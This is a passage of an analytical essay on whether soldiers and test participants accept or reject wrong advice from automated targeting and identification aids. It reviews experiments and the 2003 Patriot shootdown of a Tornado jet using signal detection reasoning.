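Warden and colleagues' own experiment shows how hard it can be to refuse to follow such an arrow. Fifty-six psychology students wore headsets and searched a room for one of 48 objects made of toy bricks. At the start of each trial, they had five seconds to study a picture of the target. The headset then showed them an arrow pointing to the target, a small map marking its position, a picture of it that stayed in view, or no aid at all.

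Half the students had an aid that failed in two of 12 trials. In those trials the target was not in the room, and the arrow or map led to a lookalike that differed from it in two ways, such as a colour and a shape. The correct response was to report that the target was absent. The researchers warned these students that the aid might be wrong.

A standard model of unaided search explains why people find an arrow so useful:

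search time = a + nT/2

Here n is the number of objects that are not the target, T is the time needed to inspect and dismiss one of them, and a is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. On average, people find the target after inspecting half of the other objects. A perfect cue replaces all those inspections with one. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, such a cue cut the average search from 10 seconds to 5, and confirming and responding took about 4.6 of those 5 seconds. The cue saves search time, but a person can catch a wrong cue only by carefully checking the indicated object before confirming it.

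| | Arrow | Picture of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when the target was in the room | 89% | 80% |
| Correct answers when only a lookalike was there | 13% | 43% |
| Average seconds taken by students who missed the error | 11 | 38 |
| Average seconds taken by students who caught it | 41 | 52 |

The map gave almost the same results as the arrow. Students were barely more likely to reject the arrow when it was wrong than when it was right. They failed to choose the marked object in 11% of trials when the arrow was right, and correctly reported that the target was absent in only 13% of trials when it was wrong. They responded more slowly to wrong arrows on average, so some may have noticed something odd and accepted the lookalike anyway.

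Warden and colleagues attribute most of these errors to automation bias, because students with no aid made mistakes in only about a third of trials. But most of those unaided trials were ordinary searches with the target in the room, so they don't show how well people can reject a lookalike without an aid. Following the arrow may have been reasonable for someone who could barely remember the target, since the arrow was right in 10 of 12 trials. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a rational searcher who can tell targets from lookalikes with a d' of 1.5 should catch 37% of the wrong arrows, while one with a d' of 0.5 should catch well under 1%.

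The students' better results with the picture suggest that memory was part of the problem. The picture also always showed the true target, even when only a lookalike was in the room, so students could check the object against it. The arrow gave only a direction, which could be wrong. An operator who sees only a box around a vehicle is similar to the students with the arrow, while one who can also see a reference photograph of the launcher is closer to those with the picture.

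Students who caught a wrong arrow took almost four times as long as those who missed it. They probably spent some of that time searching the rest of the room, because they had to decide that the target was nowhere in it. An operator with a veto only has to judge the marked object, so a refusal should take less time than the students needed.

The students still did better with the unreliable arrow than without it. The two accuracy figures with the arrow average 76% over the 12 trials, compared with about 65% for unaided search. An armed force that judged the aid by overall accuracy would therefore adopt it, although the students accepted most of its mistakes.

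*Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) reports three follow-up experiments, using a wide desktop display, an augmented-reality headset and a moving virtual-reality scene. People looked for an ordinary target, which the aid sometimes cued, and a rarer, more important one, which it never cued. They again followed wrong cues blindly, and did so slightly more when two cues appeared together, one giving the general direction and the other the exact place. People may take two cues from the same system as independent confirmation even when both rest on the same mistake. The evidence for attentional tunnelling was weaker, with only a trend towards missing the important target.

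### Soldiers at a virtual checkpoint

Gardony and colleagues (2022), in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, analysed results from 40 male active-duty soldiers who guarded a virtual reality checkpoint in a US Army experiment. In each trial, one figure in camouflage walked towards them while civilians moved around nearby. The soldiers had to decide from the camouflage pattern whether the figure was a friend to let through or an enemy to shoot. The researchers blended the two sides' patterns so that some uniforms were easy to classify and others almost impossible. The soldiers also had to report a civilian who appeared in a window.

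Each soldier worked under three conditions: with a yellow box around the approaching figure, with a soft yellow glow around it, and with no highlight. The simulated aid also made false alarms, giving each civilian a one-in-three chance of being highlighted. Three or four of the civilians in view were usually highlighted at any moment, so at most about one highlight in four was on the approaching figure.

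Neither kind of highlight changed how often the soldiers confused friends with enemies. They misjudged 7% of figures in clear uniforms, 12% of those in moderately blended uniforms and 50% of those in the most ambiguous ones. Overall, they classified 31% of friends as enemies and 15% of enemies as friends. This corresponds to a d', a measure of how well they told the two apart, of about 1.5, and shows that they tended to see an enemy when in doubt. This tendency was present even without an aid, so it came from the soldiers themselves or from the way the task was set up.

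The experiment could not test whether false highlights are harmless. The highlight showed where a figure was but not whether it was a friend or an enemy, so it gave the soldiers no judgement of identity to accept or refuse. Their only decision to shoot concerned the approaching figure, so the study did not measure whether a highlight would lead anyone to shoot a civilian. The rate of false highlights also stayed the same, so the experiment could not show whether a more or less reliable aid would have changed the soldiers' decisions.

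The highlights did not help indirectly, though Gardony and colleagues point out that they could have done so by letting soldiers spot the figure sooner and study it for longer. This was probably because the figure could appear in only four places and was easy to find without help. Soldiers decided at an average distance of 25 metres with the box and 27.7 metres without a highlight, a difference the researchers call slight. The glow frustrated soldiers more than having no highlight, and those who found it more frustrating also made more identification errors. That correlation was modest and does not show that frustration caused the errors.

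The soldiers showed no general sign of attentional tunnelling. They reported about 88% of the civilians in the windows, with little difference between the displays. But a civilian appeared in about 80% of trials, always in one of four windows and always moving slightly, so the soldiers had good reason to keep checking the windows. In Yeh's research, by contrast, the important targets that people missed were unexpected. An operator watching a marked launcher is more likely to overlook a school bus if no vehicle has used that road all day.

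*Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2022) tested military drone operators with location cues of different reliability. The 22 operators used the Army's flight simulator and had to verify each alert from a simulated target detector. In one group, 10% of the alerts were false; in the other, 30% were. The researchers wanted a method for later studies that would produce clearly different levels of trust in the detector, but trust did not differ reliably between the groups. The difference seemed larger among tired operators, but with three levels of fatigue and two detectors, each combination had only about four people. Trust ratings also don't show how many false alerts the operators would have accepted.

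### How far did students follow a soldier detector?

Some aids give a verdict on what a person has seen instead of pointing to a place. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet and others, 2001), 91 students viewed 226 slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post in Oklahoma. Some students worked alone, and the rest had an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes the method in more detail. About half of the slides contained one camouflaged soldier, and each slide appeared for three-quarters of a second. The aid, which the researchers described as a contrast detector, then showed a red circle for "present" or a green one for "absent". The students could take as long as they liked to answer and say how confident they were. The researchers told them that misses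 and false alarms were equally serious.

The students' error score was 0.27 on slides where the aid was wrong and 0.13 on slides where it was right. Each score is calculated from the students' confidence ratings and can be read as the chance that a student would rate a random empty slide as more likely to contain a soldier than a random slide that had one. A score of 0.5 means guessing, and 0 means a perfect ranking.

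The researchers called errors on the first group of slides *misuse* (relying on the aid too much) and errors on the second group *disuse* (relying on it too little). They concluded that misuse was more common, whatever the aid's reliability. But even an ideal user accepts some of a good aid's mistakes, so comparing the students with an ideal user is more useful.

In the standard model with two equal bell curves, the students' two scores imply a d' of about 1.2 from their own view of the slides. The table shows the scores an equally able person would get by using the aid in different ways, assuming the aid's mistakes are independent of the person's.

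| | Error score when the aid is wrong | Error score when the aid is right |
|---|---|---|
| The students | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Ignores the aid | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Makes ideal use of a 60% aid | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Makes ideal use of a 75% aid | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Makes ideal use of a 90% aid | 0.95 | under 0.001 |
| Copies the aid every time | 1 | 0 |

By this standard, the students followed the aid too little. Their scores match those of a person who believes the aid is right about 56% of the time, which is less often than even the worst aid was right. They also didn't give noticeably more weight to the better aids, although they knew how reliable their aid was supposed to be. The 56% estimate is rough because it averages over all three aids and depends on the model, but it agrees with Wiczorek and Meyer's finding that people give a strong aid too little weight.

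When the aid was wrong, the students could still tell many soldiers from empty terrain, since their score of 0.27 is far better than guessing. Disagreeing with the aid helped them on those slides but hurt their overall results with the aid that was right on 90% of slides. An operator who treated a comparable aid the same way would catch many wrong cues but also reject a great many right ones.

In related experiments, which Dzindolet and colleagues summarise, students saw the aid's verdict only after giving their own answer. At the end, they chose whether to be rewarded for their own answers or the aid's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials. Even among students who had learned that the aid was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own answers. In one of these experiments, about a quarter of the students explained that they trusted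 the aid less than themselves.

Dzindolet and colleagues took the contrast between the experiments as evidence that seeing the aid's verdict first causes automation bias. But the students' task also differed. In the first experiment they judged individual slides, and in the later ones they made a single choice about whose record should earn them money. Students might use an aid's advice on a difficult slide and still prefer to be paid for their own work.

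### "Friend" and "unknown"

Identification aids for soldiers can make errors that are almost all of one kind. Around 2000, the US Army was developing a device that a soldier could mount on a rifle and point at an unidentified person. The device sent a coded signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replied. It reported "friend" if it received a reply and "unknown" if it did not.

The answer "friend" is nearly always right, because an enemy can trigger it only with a working friendly transponder. The answer "unknown" covers an enemy, a civilian, an ally with different equipment, and a friendly soldier with a flat battery. The chance that it refers to an enemy is

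P(enemy, given "unknown") = enemies ÷ (enemies + friends whose transponder fails + civilians)

Suppose a patrol meets 10 enemy fighters, 20 friendly soldiers and 50 villagers, and two of the friendly soldiers have flat batteries. The device labels 62 people "unknown": the 10 enemies, the 50 villagers and the two soldiers with flat batteries. Only 16% of them are enemies. Without the villagers, 83% of the people labeled "unknown" would be enemies. A laboratory test of the electronics could find no difference between the two cases.

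In effect, "friend" is a recommendation to hold fire, while "unknown" is closer to no recommendation. A soldier who treats "unknown" as permission to shoot is relying on the machine to have recognised every friend. If the machine fails to recognise one, the soldier's own judgement has to prevent the shooting.

Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, tested this with live ammunition. Twelve military police soldiers fired M16 rifles at pop-up targets 75 to 200 metres away. In each round they saw ten enemy targets and five friendly ones, which differed in camouflage pattern, for three or four seconds each. They had orders to shoot every enemy target on sight and avoid hitting friendly ones. They wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light.

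A simulated aid answered "friend" or "unknown" through a headset when the soldier pressed a switch. One version recognised all five friends, and the other recognised three and answered "unknown" for the remaining two. The soldiers knew before each round which version they had. In a third condition they had no aid.

| | Clear goggles | Dark goggles | Very dark goggles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends shot without an aid, out of 60 | 20 | 22 | 41 |
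| Friends shot with the 60% aid, out of 60 | 9 | 12 | 17 |
| Friends shot with the perfect aid, out of 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Soldiers using the perfect aid never shot at a friend, so they always held fire when it answered "friend". Even the 60% aid roughly halved the number of friends shot. Kogler nevertheless warned that an unreliable aid could increase friendly fire if soldiers misused it. He argued that soldiers depended on the aid more in poor light, and so fired at friends it had wrongly called "unknown".

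His appendix shows that the 60% aid answered "unknown" for 24 of the 60 friends in each condition. No soldier shot more than two friends in a round with this aid, as expected if they shot only at friends it called "unknown". On that assumption, the next table compares their decisions about those friends with their decisions when they had no aid.

| | Clear goggles | Dark goggles | Very dark goggles |
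|---|---|---|---|
| Friends shot without an aid | 33% | 37% | 68% |
| "Unknown" friends shot with the 60% aid | 38% | 50% | 71% |
| Enemies not shot without an aid | 10% | 16% | 14% |
| Enemies not shot with the 60% aid | 13% | 12% | 12% |

When the aid wrongly answered "unknown" for a friend, soldiers shot the friend only slightly more often than they did with no aid. Each condition had 24 such friends, so the differences could easily be due to chance. Some increase would have been rational, because ten in 15 targets were enemies without an aid, but ten in 12 were after the 60% aid answered "unknown". A soldier who took this into account would fire on weaker evidence.

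The soldiers were better at telling friends from enemies when they could see clearly. With clear goggles, they held fire on 63% of the "unknown" friends and 13% of the enemies, a d' of about 1.4. With very dark goggles, they held fire on only 29% of those friends and 12% of the enemies, and d' fell to 0.6. Without an aid, d' fell similarly, from 1.7 to 0.6. The darkness therefore weakened their ability to catch errors, and the aid contributed little to the decline. These figures may slightly understate their ability, because some enemies may have dropped out of sight before the soldier could fire.

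When the goggles were very dark, soldiers without any aid shot nearly the same share of friends as soldiers with the 60% aid. Those with the aid estimated that their eyesight contributed 23% to their decisions in these conditions, compared with 60% when the goggles were clear. A commander who saw only these estimates could wrongly conclude that the aid had caused soldiers to stop judging for themselves and start shooting friends.

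Asking the aid took about two seconds but didn't delay the first shot. The soldiers fired at enemies after 3.3 seconds on average with an aid and 3.4 seconds without one. They may have spent less time studying the target because they were waiting for the answer, though the experiment did not record where they looked. The test had no civilians and twice as many enemies as friends. In a village where most people have no transponder, soldiers who responded to "unknown" in the same way would kill many more people who were not enemies.

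Later experiments examined whether people adjust to how reliable an "unknown" response is. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, had people use a rifle-mounted aid to decide whether to shoot simulated figures. The researchers varied how often "unknown" meant an enemy and told only some participants the rate. They measured reliance through *response bias*, another name for the criterion. People who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their bias to it more appropriately than people who had to learn it from experience. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), in *Beyond Identity*, put reliability information on the aid's display and found that this also changed people's response bias.

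Such a change can save friends without making anyone better at recognising them. Suppose there are equal numbers of friends and enemies, and transponders fail on a quarter of the friends. An "unknown" target is then an enemy 80% of the time. If both mistakes are equally bad, a soldier with a d' of 1.5 should hold fire on 43% of the "unknown" friends and 5% of the enemies. If the soldier learns that half of the transponders are failing, an "unknown" target is an enemy only 67% of the time. The soldier should then hold fire on 61% of the "unknown" friends and 11% of the enemies, which catches more errors but lets about twice as many enemies go.

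It also matters whether soldiers learn the reliability of each answer separately. A soldier told only that the device is "90% reliable" might apply that figure to both "friend" and "unknown", and so doubt "friend" too much and "unknown" too little. Separate figures would avoid this, but the figure for "unknown" would have to change whenever the mix of people in the area changed.

### When the aid chooses who should fire

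Aids that recommend an attack have had less testing than aids that find or identify targets. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) asked people to decide which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. One simulated aid supplied information needed for the choice. Others recommended which units to pair. The researchers tested each type of aid at two levels of reliability.

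People decided faster with a correct aid than without one. At the higher level of reliability, an aid's errors reduced the accuracy of people's decisions more if it recommended a choice than if it only supplied information. At the lower level, errors from both types of aid reduced accuracy.

Even a rational person would be misled when a usually reliable recommendation is wrong, so the difference between the two types of aid at the same reliability is more informative. A recommendation lets a person skip comparing the alternatives, and that comparison would reveal a mistake. Suppose an AI recommends that an artillery battery fire at a launcher, although a second battery is closer and could use a smaller shell. An officer with a list of distances and weapons may notice the second battery while choosing, but an officer who sees only the recommended battery and target would have to look for it.

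The experiment scored whether people chose the right pair, which is a stricter test than whether they rejected a bad recommendation. A person who rejected a bad recommendation and then picked another wrong pair would count as mistaken, even though a veto would have stopped the engagement. People may therefore have refused more bad recommendations than their accuracy suggests. The scores also can't show whether people accepted recommendations too readily or failed to recognise the bad ones, because telling these apart requires both a catch rate and a wrongful veto rate.

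## Do soldiers follow or refuse AI advice to strike?

Some writers on military AI expect soldiers to approve almost every attack a machine recommends, while others expect them to reject even good recommendations.

Those who expect soldiers to defer to AI point mainly to the conditions in which soldiers decide. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini) argues that time pressure, the limits of human thinking and the opacity of the software together leave people with little influence over decisions they formally control. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) warns that people under time pressure can hardly verify an AI's recommendations independently. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a commander whose aircraft have minutes of fuel left when the AI highlights a single building. By then the software has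 already determined which options the commander will consider. Soldiers may also defer because they can share the blame with the machine if the strike kills the wrong people, a motive psychologists call *moral buffering*.

Those who expect soldiers to refuse AI advice cite people's attitudes toward machines. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that legal and ethical scholars often assume, without evidence, that people will defer to AI, and overlook research in which people were reluctant to rely on algorithms when the stakes were high, as they are in a strike. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, add that people have relied on their own eyes all their lives and may prefer them to unfamiliar software, even when they believe the software is probably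 accurate.

A soldier who distrusts an AI may still approve its recommendation because there is no time to find a reason to refuse. Evidence that soldiers distrust AI therefore rebuts only part of the argument that they defer to it.

### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. In each of ten rounds, people had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, based on the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers wrote the advice, made it right or wrong at random, and described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training.

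People changed 23% of their answers after advice, and were a little more likely to do so if they were told the adviser was well tested. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion among novices and overconfidence among people who know a little.

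But changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, because someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart loses almost nothing by taking advice. In five practice rounds, people identified an average of 2.65 aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given 2.5. A further analysis separated changes that corrected an error from changes that introduced one. If a person guessed at first and then changed answers at random, 50% of the changes would correct an error. Among people with low practice scores, the share of changes that corrected an error rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

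In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covers only the easier rounds, in which every identifying feature was visible.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easy rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
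| Changed answer to match wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change answer to match right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% appear to be shares of all easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, or 1,180 in total, and received AI advice in about 44% of rounds. That gives about 519 easy rounds with advice, almost the same as the 516 in the table. The last row is a better measure because it comes from a statistical model that includes only rounds with wrong advice. The model also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians.

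The 45% figures are more misleading. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. A cadet whose first answer was right had nothing to change when the AI agreed, but seems to have been counted as rejecting right advice. If the AI was right in half of the 516 rounds, 229 rejections would mean that cadets turned down 89% of its right advice. They more likely agreed with most of it already, since they had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. Even so, they conclude that people reject right advice more often than they accept wrong advice, and these counts cannot establish that.

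The researchers suggest that military education helped the cadets resist wrong advice, but they say they cannot prove it. The civilians had identified only 52% of the practice aircraft, so they had much less reason to insist on their own answers. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds measure a person's skill poorly. The cadets were also more likely to be men and to have studied science or engineering, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians. The cadets responded similarly to AI and human advice, changing 6.5% of their answers after advice from an AI and 6.1% after advice from a human analyst. The description of the adviser's testing mattered more. They changed 8.5% of their answers when the testing was described as extensive and 4.6% when it was described as incomplete.

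### Following a robot that guessed

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which most people gave way to a robot's advice. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and its opinions were random. Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right.

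In the first experiment, 135 people worked with a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of one. When the robot disagreed with them, they changed their identification 58% of the time. In the second, 423 people worked online with one of three virtual robots and changed their identification 67% of the time. Even with a plain machine that answered in a text box, people changed their identification in 65% of disagreements, so the humanoid's face and gestures explain little of the effect. Before hearing from the robot, people correctly identified 72% of targets in the first experiment and 65% in the second. When it disagreed, their accuracy fell to 54% and 41%.

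Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust. The advice was no better than a coin toss, but the participants could not easily have known that. The researchers argue that people might have inferred a fault because the robot disagreed with them half the time, but twelve trials give little evidence of one. A person who is right 72% of the time, working with a robot that is right 90% of the time, should expect to disagree with it in about 32% of trials if their errors are independent. Even then, about one in six twelve-trial sessions would have six or more disagreements. The online participants also rated the robot's ability at the task well above their own, at 3.8 out of 5 compared with 2.9, and given that belief it was reasonable to follow the robot.

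The participants deferred selectively. In the first experiment, those who changed their answers had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept them. People were also more reluctant to change an answer of "civilian" than an answer of "enemy". With a real weapon, that reluctance would make it harder to persuade a soldier to strike than to hold fire.

### Labels that made no detectable difference

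Officer trainees in Australia hardly responded to AI labels in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026). Their task was to use a simulated remote weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In each 20-second clip, an actor appeared with either a weapon or a harmless object, and the trainee clicked to shoot or let the clip run. Some clips carried labels imitating those of object-recognition software, and half of the labels were wrong. Fifty-four trainees watched clear video, and another 27 watched darker, blurred video.

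| Correct decisions | Right label | No label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear video | 79% | 78% | 76% |
| Blurred video | 69% | 67% | 72% |

The paper assigns these percentages to one of its two sets of clips, but they average out to its totals for both. The labels had no statistically significant effect in either set, but with so few trainees the study could have missed a sizeable one, especially in the blurred video. In the first set, the margin of error is wide enough that a correct label could have lowered accuracy to 39% or raised it to 67% on a clip that trainees otherwise judged correctly half the time.

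Dobos and colleagues, who report on the same experiments, suggest that trainees discounted the labels because the researchers had warned them that the labels could be wrong. Many trainees also said they stopped trusting the AI once they noticed its first mistake. Because half of the labels were wrong, ignoring them was the best policy and protected the trainees from the AI's errors.

The trainees also made errors of their own. One of the harmless objects was an oddly shaped camera. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues estimate from their model that in clear video, with a wrong label and an actor in military clothing, trainees made the correct decision 94% of the time if the actor held a rifle but only 32% of the time if he held the camera, which means they usually shot him. The researchers describe the trainees as hesitant to pull the trigger, which is hard to reconcile with that figure.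 Trainees were also overwhelmingly confident in their decisions, including the wrong ones. A reliable AI could have prevented many of these shootings, but only if the trainees had believed it.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The largest study of military personnel, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, reports two experiments on strike decisions using a replica of an AI decision-support system from real targeting work. The 2,015 Israeli participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike was likely to cause heavy civilian harm, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes a plan to compare intelligence from an AI with intelligence from human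 analysts. Shereshevsky writes that people were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers, and that the study found no sign of automation bias.

This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically prefer advice from a machine to advice from a person. Whether it shows aversion, meaning that they trust an AI less than its accuracy warrants, depends on how accurate the two sources were and what participants had reason to believe about them. An officer who thinks intelligence from humans is somewhat better should approve fewer strikes based on AI.

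The gap should also widen as the expected harm rises, even if the difference in trust is small. Suppose an officer believes that human intelligence identifies the target correctly 95% of the time and the AI 90% of the time. If a wrongful strike is as bad as a wrongful veto, the officer should approve both strikes, because each is more likely than not to be right. If a wrongful strike is ten times as bad, the chance of being right must exceed about 91%, so the officer should approve the strike based on human intelligence and refuse the one based on AI.

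More detailed information narrowed the gap between approvals of the AI's recommendations and approvals of the human officers' recommendations. Shereshevsky writes that it eliminated the gap, while the abstract more cautiously states that it reduced the aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. According to a reader's summary under Schneier's post, the added information was three items of source data for each strike. A later section covers whether explanations help people catch errors. The Israeli result alone cannot settle this, because people may approve more strikes for two different reasons. The invented figures below show the difference. In each row, an officer reviews 100 recommendations, 20 of which are wrong.

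| | Strikes approved | Right strikes approved | Wrong strikes approved | Catch rate | Wrongful veto rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little detail | 60 | 54 | 6 | 70% | 32.5% |
| More detail makes the officer more willing to approve | 70 | 62 | 8 | 60% | 22.5% |
| More detail helps the officer recognise errors | 70 | 66 | 4 | 80% | 17.5% |

If officers approve 70 of 100 strikes based on human intelligence, the gap disappears in both of the last two rows, even though one officer now approves more wrong strikes than before and the other approves fewer. To tell the two officers apart, researchers would have to include strikes they knew to be mistaken and count how many of those strikes participants approved. Approval rates show how cautious participants were about AI, but not whether their caution stopped the mistaken strikes.

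### Refusing more and catching more

The experiments with aircraft and robots did have known answers, so we can estimate both rates for them. A person with a veto would refuse advice whenever it contradicted their final answer. The table compares refusals based on people's first answers with refusals based on their final answers. The figures for the robot come from the published averages. Those for the aircraft are rougher, because they assume that half of the advice was right and that people's first answers were as accurate as their practice answers.

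| | Catch rate, first answer | Wrongful veto rate, first answer | Catch rate, after advice | Wrongful veto rate, after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets with aircraft | 77% | 23% | 69% | 12% |
| Civilians with aircraft | 52% | 48% | 34% | 38% |
| People with the robot, in person | 72% | 28% | 34% | 9% |
| People with the robot, online | 65% | 35% | 20% | 15% |

The civilians and the people who met the robot in person both caught about a third of the wrong advice, but the civilians refused more than four times as large a share of the right advice. The civilians refused 36% of all advice, compared with 21% for the people who met the robot, which could make them look more independent, although their extra refusals stopped no additional errors. The civilians' figures depend on the assumption that 52% of their first answers were right. If 60% were right, they would have caught 42% of the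 wrong advice and refused 30% of the right advice, so they would still have been poor at telling wrong advice from right.

The cadets also refused more often than the people with the robot. They rejected about 40% of all advice, but mostly when it was wrong, most likely because they could recognise the aircraft. Telling the civilians to be more sceptical would not help them recognise the aircraft.

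Every group caught fewer errors after hearing the advice than its first answers would have caught. Part of that drop comes with accepting more correct advice, a trade-off that would be worthwhile if the adviser were good. If the advice were right 90% of the time, the cadets' final rates would lead to 31 wrong approvals and about 108 wrongful refusals per 1,000 recommendations, compared with 23 and 207 for their first answers. That is an improvement unless a wrong approval is more than about 12 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. The advice in these experiments was right only half the time, so the results show how far worthless advice can mislead people but are much weaker evidence of how people would use a good AI.

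### Why the results differ

What people could see for themselves best explains the contrast between the robot and the Australian labels. The Australian trainees could see the actor until they decided, while the people with the robot had only a fading memory of a symbol, and many of them were unsure of it. Horowitz and Kahn found a similar difference within a single experiment, where the same people changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, which had less time or a hidden feature. An analyst with a clear view of a truck is in the trainees' position, while one who receives a risk score computed from thousands of phone records is closer to the people with the robot.

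People also learned about the adviser's reliability in different ways. The cadets had only a sentence about its testing, and they gave more weight to the adviser with the better description. The Australian trainees saw mistakes they could recognise and quickly lost trust. The people with the robot were told that it was fallible but never saw it proved wrong. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes studies in which people learn the truth after each decision and come to trust accurate machines more than inaccurate ones. A warning that an AI can fail therefore seems to have less effect than seeing it fail.

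It may also matter whether people decide before or after they see the advice. The cadets and the people with the robot committed to an answer before they received any advice, which may have made them more willing to defend it. An operator reviewing a cue usually sees the machine's answer first, as the Australian trainees did when a label was on the screen.

Some decisions about strikes have no right answer to check against. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who worked with a robot or human adviser for three months in a command exercise. The cadets then decided how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in a fictional war. Their adviser first recommended the choice with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and 30 cadets moved towards it. The shift was about as common with a robot adviser (49%)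 as with a human one (48%). The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 changed their answer again. Sixteen returned to their original answer. Every cadet received advice, so some might have changed their answers only because the researchers asked again. Still, soldiers who would reject an AI's mistaken identification may be much easier to sway on how many civilian deaths a target is worth.

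Time pressure is central to the argument that soldiers defer to AI, but it explains little of the difference between these results. The people with the robot could think for as long as they liked, and most still deferred. Some Australian trainees complained that the 20-second clips felt too long. The aircraft task had a time limit, but it applied to the first identification, not to the response to advice. None of these experiments shows what soldiers do when they can check a recommendation but have only seconds to do it.

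These experiments also don't show what happens after hundreds of decisions. The cadets made ten identifications, and the people with the robot and the Australian trainees made twelve, whereas reports from Gaza and Iran describe AI-assisted targeting on a scale of thousands. In the complacency experiments of the 1990s, people began to overlook the failures of a machine whose reliability stayed constant only after about 20 minutes. The adviser in the newer experiments was also wrong half the time, which gave people who could see its mistakes good reason to stay alert. A soldier whose AI has been right 200 times in a row has much less reason to examine the next recommendation, and no experiment described here put anyone in that position.

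## How have human vetoes worked on real weapons?

Unlike the people in the experiments, the crew of a real weapon may die if they refuse a correct cue. They also leave a much less complete record than an experimenter does. Inquiries usually follow disasters, so they describe errors that a person let through and rarely any that a person stopped. They can still establish how reliable a cue was, what else the person could see, how much time the person had and what the consequences of refusing would have been.

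### Patriot batteries in Iraq

A Patriot battery is a US Army unit that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies whatever the radar detects, and the crew can approve each shot or let the computer fire unless they stop it. Late on 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a battery destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The battery had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*.

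According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The computer had compared the jet's speed, height and angle of descent with very broad criteria. A press account in the AI Incident Database says they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available, and The Cove says they covered missiles from around the world. In signal detection terms, the designers had set a low criterion.

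The cue was almost worthless in that war, although the crew could not easily have known it. Anti-radiation missiles normally come from aircraft, and Iraq's air force never took off. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so if the computer had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms and no correct cues, for a PPV of zero.

The battery's crew had little other evidence. They sent the jet an electronic "friend or foe" request and got no reply. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, though it seemed to the jet's crew to be working. As with Kogler's rifle-mounted device, no reply could mean an enemy or a friend with broken equipment. The jet was also flying as one of a pair, which might have looked odd for a missile. Headquarters' wider picture of the airspace would have been the best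 independent evidence, but the battery was working on its own because its communications equipment had not arrived.

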